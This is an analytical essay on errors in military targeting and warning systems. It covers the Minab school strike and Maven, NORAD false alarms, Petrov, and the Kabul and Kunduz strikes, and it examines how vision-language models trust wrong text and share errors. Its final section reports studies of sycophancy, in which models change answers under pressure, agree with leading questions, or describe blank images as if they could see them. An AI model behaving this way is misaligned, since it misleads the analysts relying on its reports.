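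These accounts can be reconciled. The officials who spoke in March were mainly explaining where the false label came from, which was a record older than any of the AI in use. The later account helps explain why nobody caught the error. If staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, they relied too much on AI, even though no model ever classified the school as a base.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well describe the product accurately, but Palantir later added a feature to re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed, which suggests that its customers wanted such a check.

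Much remains unknown about the language model's role in the system. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither report shows that the model suggested the school, read its record or saw a picture of it.

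The physical evidence is public. Weapons experts identified missile remnants as parts of a Tomahawk, satellite images show the fence and the playground, and the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike". The DIA code, the 2019 note, the bypassed alerts and the reliance on Maven are known only from unnamed officials. Several news organisations have reported parts of this account, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

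A UN fact-finding mission also reported in September that there are "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission found that American forces had deliberately targeted the building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. It did not find that they knew the building was a school, and it attributed their failure to recognise this to recklessness, which it considered worse than negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

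The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a version in April, and Cohen reported in July that the command had held it since. The DIA had not carried out the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but Cohen's other sources said both could have gone ahead. Bloomberg then learned that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

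### Whether an automated check would have caught it

Some targeting experts have suggested using software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. In this case, plenty of public information was available. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents years of photographs of the pupils and their activities, and the school also appeared in a local business listing.

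So a cross-check would very probably have flagged this building. Whether it would be practical across a whole target list depends on how many false flags it would produce. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian, and that the check catches 8 of them but also flags 5 percent of the real military sites. Reviewers would receive about 58 flags, and about one in seven would be right. Most flags would be wrong, but examining 58 buildings closely is far less work than examining 1,000, and wrongly delaying 50 strikes on fixed sites would usually do little harm compared with hitting eight civilian buildings.

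The check would perform worse elsewhere. A village school with no website might not appear on any map. Map pins are often slightly misplaced, so the pin for a school beside a base may fall on the wrong building. An enemy who knew about the check could register its bases as schools, which is a good reason for a flag to trigger a review instead of removing the target automatically. Comparing old and new satellite images avoids false listings, but most changes to a military site do not make it civilian.

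The bigger problem is that commanders bypassed the alerts planners already had. A more specific message, such as "public listings show a primary school here", would have been much harder to dismiss than a general notice about old data. But in the days before the war, Central Command had one person on its civilian-harm team, and it is unclear who would have reviewed the flags. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such incidents often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

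Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in much more information than the current human-led process. This assumes that a model given both the old label and the picture would have relied on the picture.

### When the text and the picture disagree

Researchers can test that assumption by giving a vision-language model a picture together with a sentence that contradicts it. In a simple version, the model first identifies a building from the picture alone. It then sees the same picture with a false record attached. Let *N* be the number of buildings it identified correctly without the record, and *K* the number of those for which it switches to the record's answer. The rate at which text overrides the picture is

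*K* / *N*.

Counting only the buildings the model had identified correctly matters, because relying on the text is reasonable when the model cannot make out the picture.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten vision-language models on four tasks that depend mainly on the picture. They added text that matched the picture, contradicted it or was irrelevant. When the two conflicted, the models relied disproportionately on the text, and wrong text substantially reduced their accuracy. The researchers called this "blind faith in text".

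Models with larger language components favoured the text slightly less. The order of the inputs also affected this bias, which is worrying because a developer might choose the order for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Training on examples with varied text, including wrong text, reduced the bias. The researchers suggested that it may arise because models are trained on far more pure text than text paired with images.

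A model may also favor information learned in training over what a picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Average accuracy was about 17 percent, and the models often gave the correct count for the familiar version. Writing the subject's name into the picture lowered accuracy further, even though the name did not state a wrong count, because it strengthened the expectation of the familiar version.

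Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models may resist wrong text much better. Neither experiment tested satellite analysis, so we can't apply the rates directly to a case like Minab. The finding is still a reason to doubt that a model would automatically have caught the error.

Giving a model a target record and a recent image is the same test with higher stakes. The record describes the building in the image in one short, unqualified sentence, so it looks relevant and reliable. The contrary evidence is faint lines on asphalt and a gap in a wall, which the model has to interpret. A model could recognize the playground and still answer "naval base", just as the excavator models called scenes hazardous even when the worker was well clear.

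In these experiments the added text is often false by design, but most target records are true, so siding with the record is usually correct. If 94 percent of records are right, as in the example above, a model that repeats them will be 94 percent accurate and will misidentify every converted school. Testers therefore need to report results separately for true and false records, because otherwise a model that ignores pictures will score well.

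Developers also shouldn't train a model to always believe the picture. The image may show the wrong site or be older than the record, and a military unit can occupy a former school without repainting it. Often the most useful answer is that the image and the record disagree, with the date of each and the features that conflict. Neither experiment focused on how often models volunteer such a warning. A tester can measure this by counting how many conflicts the model mentions without prompting and how often it reports a conflict where none exists.

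The date also has to reach the model. Many systems search a database and paste the results into the model's input, a method called retrieval. The search typically ranks records by how well they match the query, so an old record of the right building can rank as high as a new one. If the model then summarises the record and leaves out its date, the next reader sees a 13-year-old claim in a new document. Retrieval also covers only the databases that engineers have connected. A model that could search only the official target database would not have found the analyst's 2019 note, so the picture would have been its only evidence against the label.

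## Sources that share an error

A new summary of an old target record can't confirm the record, because whoever wrote the summary never looked at the building. If the record is wrong, the summary is wrong too, but an analyst who reads both may think that one confirms the other.

Suppose the prior odds that an object is hostile are 1 to 1,000, and three reports call it hostile, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. If the reports err independently, the ratios multiply:

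(1/1,000) × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8.

If the three reports are independent, the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. If the second and third only repeat the first, only one likelihood ratio counts, so the odds are 20 to 1,000, a probability of 2 percent. The person who receives the reports may be unable to tell which case applies.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the reports come from separate sensors, but a common fault makes all of them report a threat in 1 of every 100 harmless cases. Even if the sensors never miss a real threat, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous report is at most 100 (1/0.01), which raises the probability of a threat in this example to at most 9 percent. Adding a fortieth sensor would barely help, but halving the rate of the common fault would double the maximum likelihood ratio. On the *Vincennes*, several watchstanders agreed that the airliner was descending,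 but some had probably heard it from each other.

### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

The designers of nuclear early-warning systems had good reason to worry about shared errors, because an attack on any given night is extremely unlikely and a mistake could be catastrophic. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the American solution. Satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, and minutes later ground radars track the missile itself. Requiring both detections before believing in an attack is called dual phenomenology.

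Using sensors that rely on different physics helps because whatever causes an error in one type seldom causes the same error in another. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and reported a missile attack. In October 1979 another radar misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. An infrared satellite would not have detected a launch in either case. Conversely, some natural phenomena look like a rocket flame in infrared but give a radar nothing to track.

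In 1979, officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine conferences. If each of the 78 detections had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding with an unrelated false detection by the other type of sensor, the two types would falsely agree about once every 130 years. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented to illustrate how much protection independence can give.

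That protection does not cover faults in the system where the two streams of data meet. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, processed data from both types of sensor, and its spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications fault might send out false information two or three times a year. Such a fault can produce a false satellite detection and a false radar detection at the same time.

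The rule also has drawbacks. If each type of sensor independently detected 95 percent of attacks, requiring both would miss almost 10 percent. Waiting for both also takes time, because radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes into a flight of about 30 minutes. The United States therefore applies the rule most strictly to retaliatory launches. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two different sources must confirm an incoming missile before such a launch. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines, a less drastic step, on much weaker evidence.

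### The test attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it did not look like a local glitch. But all three command posts were seeing the output of NORAD's computers, where a simulated attack had entered the live warning system.

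*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation, most of it written by Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary. SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed contradictions. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. Brown specified that the satellites and radars were working normally, which made the lack of detections strong evidence against an attack. An emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, but ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

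Brown was responsible for the system he was defending. The National Security Archive has since reported that eight minutes after the warning appeared, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". Both accounts can be right only if different command posts reached opposite conclusions.

A simulated attack from test software running on NORAD's computers moved into the live display. Press reports mistakenly blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure "could not be replicated". According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million.

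*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a similar, earlier mistake in the Soviet Union. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The training data showed an attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

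### The faulty chip of 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. SAC's bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

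According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers soon dismissed the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

In 1979, false data entered NORAD's computers before they sent out copies, so the copies agreed. In 1980, a fault corrupted the copies separately, so they disagreed. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Investigators concluded that a faulty chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, differently for each command post. Disagreement between copies is therefore good evidence of a fault, but copies of false data also agree if they are made correctly.

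NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned and the bomber crews started their engines again. But the diagnosis remained uncertain, as Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests. The remedies did not depend on this diagnosis. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and added a display of what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

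A phone call from this period shows how much the separate data mattered. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former Defense Secretary Robert Gates writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told at 3 a.m. that the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. A minute before he meant to call the president, Brzezinski learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because of the hour and because a chip writing 2s could produce the number 2,200.

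The timing of the false alarms also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that they could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise included a launch whose projected path seemed to reach the United States. If the simulated attack had appeared then, the satellites would have shown real launches, though only four.

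A false alarm can also trigger reactions that seem to confirm it. During the June alarm, an American airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind. Each side would then have taken the other's reaction to the same chip failure as new evidence of hostile intent.

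### What Petrov could know in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer alert indicated that an early-warning satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States, and then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, usually explained as sunlight.

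Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists the ground radars, which showed nothing unusual, among Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. But an account on armscontrol.ru puts the radars' warning time at up to 15 minutes and the satellites' at perhaps 30, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour in a real attack either. Petrov told a Russian news agency that he had called the alarm false after two minutes. The lack of radar detections was very weak evidence at that point, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

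Petrov had better reasons to doubt the warning. Operators who checked the satellite's pictures saw no missiles. Their check relied on the same satellite as the computer, so it could reveal an error in the software but not necessarily one in the optics. Petrov also thought that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, an argument that didn't depend on the satellite being right. And he distrusted the system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier.

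Much of this rests on Petrov's own word. Podvig calls documentary evidence of Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent", and the rest of the story comes mainly from memoirs and other interviews. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) points out that Petrov said in some interviews that the operators' observations had helped him decide, and in others that he had been forbidden to use them. The article is openly hostile to Petrov's fame and relies heavily on one retired general, but the inconsistency matters because it concerns the most direct evidence Petrov had. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), Podvig nevertheless sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account.

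Podvig doubts that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was more worried. In an interview quoted in Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, he called the Soviet Union "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly". Podvig's argument is stronger on what the procedures required, but nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed them.

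Russia still has trouble meeting the two-sensor standard. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) reported that Russia lacked reliable confirmation by both satellite and radar, and a December 2025 post listed in *Early warning*, a blog archive on Russian nuclear forces, described its satellites as "not in good shape". A country with only one working type of sensor has to either trust that single source or wait for other evidence of an attack.

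### Counting the same observation twice

Data links create a less visible version of the problem. Suppose ship A estimates an aircraft's height and sends the estimate to ship B, which has no radar contact of its own and sends it back. If A treats the returned estimate as a new observation, its confidence in the estimate rises without any new evidence.

Engineers express the uncertainty of an estimate as a variance, the average squared error. When two estimates are independent, the best combination has a variance *P* given by

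1/*P* = 1/*P*_A + 1/*P*_B.

If A's estimate has a variance of 1 and B returns it ten times, this formula gives a variance of 1/11. The typical error appears to shrink more than threefold, although nobody has measured the height again.

Relaying is only one reason that estimates can share an error. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes drones that share tracks over water, also lists shared prior assumptions, overlapping observations and common models of how targets move. In a large network, nobody may know how strongly two estimates are correlated.

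The drones use covariance intersection, a method that stays cautious whatever the correlation. For a single quantity, such as height, the combined variance and estimate are

1/*P* = *ω*/*P*_A + (1 − *ω*)/*P*_B

*x* = *P* × (*ω* *x*_A/*P*_A + (1 − *ω*) *x*_B/*P*_B).

The weight *ω* is between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose it to make the result as precise as possible. Because the two weights, *ω* and 1 − *ω*, add up to 1, the estimates together count as one observation instead of two.

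Suppose A puts the aircraft at 10,000 feet and B at 12,000, both with a variance of 1 (in thousands of feet, squared). Either method gives 11,000 feet if *ω* is one half. The formula for independent estimates claims a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1. If the correlation between the two errors is *ρ*, the true variance of the average is

(1 + *ρ*)/2,

which is 0.5 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Covariance intersection therefore assumes the worst case.

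When the sources estimate a single quantity, the method does no better than keeping the more precise estimate. It is more useful when each source is precise about something different. Suppose A's variance is 1 for distance and 4 across the line of sight, and B, looking from the side, has the reverse. With *ω* at one half, the combined variance is 1.6 in both directions. That is twice the 0.8 that the independence formula would give, but the total of 3.2 is still less than the 5 from either source alone.

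A similar rule works for labels. It raises each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. With equal powers, three reports that each have a ratio of 20 give 20^(1/3) × 20^(1/3) × 20^(1/3) = 20, and the probability in the opening example stays at 2 percent.

This caution wastes information when the sources are independent. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, recommends having each unit share only what is new in its latest measurement, where possible, and using covariance intersection where that is not enough. Covariance intersection also requires each source's stated uncertainty to be accurate and both estimates to refer to the same object. It could not have exposed the simulated attack of 1979, because it prevents repeated reports from causing overconfidence but does not detect whether those reports are false.

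### When AI models make the same mistake

People often ask several AI models the same question and take the majority answer to get a more reliable result. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but recent studies suggest they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Errors were correlated, and the correlation was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models.

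*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

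Vision-language models have the same problem. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 of them from eight families on questions about images and found that they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. A standard formula shows how a moderate correlation could have this effect. If *n* voters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 17 voters and a correlation of 0.3, this is 2.9, and no number of extra voters with the same correlation could raise it above 3.3.

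On 1.5 to 6.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but related models outvoted it. Bugaud recovered 18 to 26 percentage points of accuracy on these questions by having each family of models vote internally before the families voted against each other. Across all questions, Bugaud's best method improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.5 percent.

Models from different developers can also fail together. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six examples in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer while largely ignoring the relevant part of the image. The researchers looked for such cases, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

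Some wrong answers may be so plausible that even unrelated models choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate this effect from similarity between particular models. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The researchers count the pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, then compare that count with what they would expect from the two models' error rates and the other models' tendency to agree on wrong answers to that question. A shared error does equal harm whatever its cause, but the remedy differs. A different second model may help if the two are too similar, but if the picture itself is misleading, the operator needs other evidence.

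Suppose one model misidentifies 10 percent of vehicles and an equally accurate second model checks its answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of vehicles and both are right on 81 percent. Even if they always choose the same wrong label when both err, only about 1.2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If the second model repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong on 6 percent of vehicles and both are right on 86 percent, so about 6.5 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. The check still helps, but far less than someone who assumed independence would expect.

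Asking one model several times is an even weaker check. Repetition averages out the randomness in its answers, but every answer comes from the same training and the same picture. Rewording the question is a better test because it can reveal that an answer depends on the wording. An operator who gets three different identifications from five prompts learns that the model is unreliable on this image, but learns much less if all five agree. A prompt that mentions the first answer, such as a request to confirm that the object is a missile launcher, makes agreement even less informative. Human reviewers also lose some of their independence if they see the model's answer first.

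The designers of a warning system can argue from physics that sunlight will not fool a radar. They have no comparable reason to expect two AI models from different companies to err independently, since the models may share much of their training data. Testers have to measure shared errors on the specific task, because models that err independently on street scenes may not do so on satellite images. Giving the second model different evidence is usually a better safeguard than choosing a different model. A radar image can show whether a vehicle-sized metal object is present under cloud or camouflage that would mislead any model looking at a photograph. But if both models also receive the same outdated target record, they may still make the same error.

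## Interpreting surveillance video under an expectation

Analysts who hear the same warning before watching the same video share a source of error, because the warning affects how each of them interprets it. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief.

A prior belief is not in itself a bias, and an analyst who ignored good intelligence would make more mistakes. But when a man puts a heavy bag into a car, the likelihood ratio depends on how often bombers do that compared with other people, not on how strongly the analyst already suspects him. Bayes' rule uses the prior odds only once, so an analyst who treats the bag as stronger evidence because of an earlier warning is counting the warning twice.

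### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American forces were in the last days of their withdrawal from Afghanistan. A suicide bomber had just killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, and American forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews picked out a white Corolla and followed it for eight hours.

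The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, was a longtime employee of a California-based aid group, according to The Washington Times (2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the main review of the strike. The Intercept (2021) reports that Said did not disclose the specific intelligence that led the drone crews to Ahmadi. He did suggest that picking up a laptop bag and driving a Corolla, a common car in Afghanistan, had counted against Ahmadi.

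US Central Command began an inquiry shortly after the strike. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) says that the command never completed it and released 66 partly redacted pages only after a lawsuit. According to the New York Times account of these files, quoted by Truthout, analysts wrongly concluded that a package in the car contained explosives because of its size and how carefully the men handled it. They also took the driver's erratic route as a sign that he was evading surveillance, though running errands across a city also involves an erratic route. Security-camera footage that The New York Times obtained in 2021 showed Ahmadi loading containers of water that afternoon.

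The car then pulled into the courtyard of Ahmadi's family home, near the airport. Major General Christopher Donahue authorised the strike, and the missile killed three men and seven children, all civilians.

Said's team interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), but the full report is classified. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch and that nobody noticed at the time. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the data while the strike team had hours.

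That is a fair defence for missing the child, but not for misjudging the package, which the analysts had seen and discussed. The video also didn't show everyone present. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes a witness in the released files who said that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard". If walls or trees can hide a family, a courtyard that looks empty is weak evidence that nobody is there.

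A simple calculation shows how much damage small misreadings can do. Suppose the odds that this car carried a bomb were 1 to 1,000 in the morning, and that the analysts then saw five slightly unusual acts. If bombers are 1.2 times as likely as other drivers to do each of them, the five acts together multiply the odds by

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5,

which gives a probability of about 0.25 percent. If the analysts expect a bomber and treat each act as three times as likely from one, they multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and arrive at about 20 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the acts as independent. But it explains why eight hours of surveillance did not protect Ahmadi. Anyone does dozens of things in eight hours, so watching longer gave the analysts more acts to misread.

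Commanders had a reason to act on a fairly low probability. If we count only deaths, and assume that a wrongful strike kills 10 people and a missed bomber kills 182, the odds rule from the first section favours firing when the probability of a bomber is above about 5 percent. The inflated estimate is well above that threshold, and the correct estimate is far below it. The calculation leaves out the bystanders who would die even in a correct strike.

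Said called the strike "very unique" and advised against drawing conclusions about drone strikes in general. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his account raises questions about the underlying method. The objection seems right, because although the deadline and the recent bombing were unusual, crews often have to judge strangers from their movements, and nothing in the calculation above is specific to Kabul. Said's recommendations also applied beyond this strike. According to The Post Millennial, the review called for stronger measures against confirmation bias, and one proposal was to give strike teams someone whose job is to question their conclusions.

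### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its crew meant to attack a Taliban-controlled building but instead fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), about 400 metres away, killing 42 people.

U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives the official findings from interviews with more than 65 witnesses. It explains how the search began in a passage quoted by KPBS (2016). The aircraft was at first too far away for the crew to find the target building, and when they entered its coordinates, the targeting system pointed them to an open field. They then looked for a building that matched a description from Afghan forces, which had reached them through the special forces commander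 and an air controller on the ground, who relayed it by radio. The hospital matched that description in general terms.

A sensor operator on the crew warned that this might be the wrong building and suggested another. After several exchanges with the ground, the crew turned their weapons back to the hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the crew had become "fixated" on the physical description despite "contradictory indicators", according to The Guardian. By his account, the targeting system had pointed to the correct building once the aircraft flew closer. The crew had some reason to distrust the system, which had just directed them to a field, but its second reading deserved more trust than the first because an error caused by distance should shrink as the aircraft approaches.

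The no-strike list was correct, unlike the equivalent list in Minab, which was out of date. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American officials, and the military had entered them in its database. But the gunship took off without a normal briefing or the no-strike data, and its crew had no ready access to the database in flight. Checking the coordinates they had received from the ground would not have helped, because those were for the Taliban building. Someone had to check where the guns were pointing. Campbell said the crew sent that position to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed that the position matched the hospital's.

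MSF (2015) describes the same night from inside the hospital. Staff had put two flags on the roof the day before, and the building was one of the few in the city with full electricity. They reported a calm night, with no armed fighters in the compound and no shooting nearby. The American investigation later accepted that no one had fired from the hospital. Central Command said the building had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night. Both accounts may be right, since an MSF flag is not a red cross and its colours do not show in an infrared image. The lights and the quiet are harder to dismiss, because a brightly lit building with no fighting around it is an unlikely Taliban position during a battle.

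The two sides also disagree about how long the attack lasted. Central Command puts it between 2:08 and 2:38 a.m. MSF says it lasted about an hour, possibly an hour and a quarter. MSF's call log shows the first call to the military at 2:19, a plea at 2:56 for the strikes to stop, and a message at 3:13 that they had stopped. These messages may have lagged behind events because people in Kabul and New York sent them, but staff at the hospital also remembered about an hour. The official accounts differ on how the attack ended. Campbell said in 2015 that the gunship had already stopped firing when commanders realised the mistake, which would mean they realised it too late to save anyone. The later summary says the ground commander realised it and halted the strike.

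The most serious dispute is about intent. MSF said that from inside the hospital the attack looked "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy", but that it did not know why. It noted that the strikes hit the main building precisely and left the others comparatively untouched. But a crew who mistook the hospital for a Taliban building would have aimed just as carefully, so we cannot tell from the precision whether they knew it was a hospital. MSF also disclosed that two days before the attack, an official in Washington had asked whether many Taliban were "holed up" there. Someone in the government therefore had suspicions about the hospital, but no public evidence connects the question to the aircrew.

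MSF's charge of negligence is much stronger, because it does not depend on intent and the American findings support a good deal of it. The investigation identified 16 service members for possible discipline, and the commander in Afghanistan concluded that some had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. He did not call this a war crime, a term Central Command said is typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF replied that a grave breach of humanitarian law does not require intent. It also called the administrative punishments out of proportion to the harm and repeated its request for an independent investigation.

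### How many other objects would fit

MSF complained that its hospital was attacked because it was the nearest large building to an open field and "roughly matched" a description. A similar error occurred in Kabul, where a car matched a warning. In both cases, people had a description, found something that fitted it and became more confident as they looked. Neither investigation describes anyone estimating how many harmless cars or buildings would have fitted equally well.

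The estimate is easy to use. Let *q* be the probability that the real target is somewhere in the search area and fits the description, and *m* the number of harmless objects there that would probably fit it too. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that any one matching object is the target is roughly

*q* / (*q* + *m*).

Suppose the crew over Kunduz were 90 percent sure that the Taliban building was in the area, and two other large buildings fitted the description. The chance that they had picked the right one was then 0.9/2.9, or 31 percent. In Kabul, thousands of other cars might have fitted the description of a white Corolla. If 5,000 did, the description alone would give at most a 1 in 5,000 chance that a given car was the right one, and any further confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as the undisclosed intelligence about Ahmadi.

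A camera makes *m* easy to forget because it shows the candidate in close-up and not the rest of the city. The sensor operator over Kunduz partly corrected for this by pointing out a second building. If two buildings fit the description equally well, neither can have more than a 50 percent chance of being the target. Repeating the description could not have shown which building was the target, so the crew needed to ask about something that differed between them, such as the lights.

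### When the prompt suggests the answer

An analyst who asks a vision-language model "Is he loading explosives into the car?" also gives it an expectation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, whether or not the user is right. *PENDULUM*, a 2025 benchmark for this behaviour in multimodal models, cites earlier work that traces it to training on human preferences, since a model trained to give answers that people rate highly also learns to repeat their beliefs. Sycophancy has a different cause from confirmation bias in people, but it can have the same effect on how an ambiguous picture is interpreted.

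Very little pressure can make a model change its answer. *PENDULUM* (2025) describes FlipFlop, an experiment in which leading text-only models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average when asked "Are you sure?", and became less accurate. *SyPS* (2026), also on text, gives examples in which a model reverses its verdict on the same item when the user adds emotional pressure or asks for validation. These examples were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they do not show how common it is.

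Images seem to make the problem worse. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found that multimodal models agreed with misleading users more readily when the input included an image, and more so at lower resolutions. This is partly reasonable because a blurred image is weaker evidence, but it is a bad property for surveillance, where a person may be only a few pixels tall and an analyst most wants a second opinion.

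Models can even answer questions about pictures that show nothing. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested models with blacked-out images and classified 28.1 percent of cases as "visual sycophancy", in which the model answered as if it could see something, and 47.8 percent as refusals. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.9 percent visual sycophancy because it counted the refusals too. More accurate models made up fewer answers, and one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, did so only 1.1 percent of the time. But when human readers checked 25 invented answers, they found no sign in 20 of them that the image was blank, so a person reading only the answer would usually not have known.

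A leading question can make a model's agreement much weaker evidence. In an invented example, a model asked a neutral question reports a weapon in 80 percent of pictures that contain one and 10 percent of those that do not, so the likelihood ratio of its report is 8. When asked "Is that a weapon?", it agrees in 95 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A tester who tries the leading question only on pictures of real weapons will see accuracy rise from 80 to 95 percent and wrongly conclude that the prompt helps.

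It also matters whether a suggestion changes only the model's final answer or its description of the image as well. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) separately measures whether a model's written reasoning adopts the user's answer and whether its description of the image changes from the one it gave without pressure. A careful reader can notice when a changed answer contradicts the description, but if the description has changed too, it looks like new visual evidence. An analyst who has told the model about a bomb threat may read that a man is "carefully loading a heavy package" and take this as support for the threat, even though the analyst's own prompt led the model to add "carefully."

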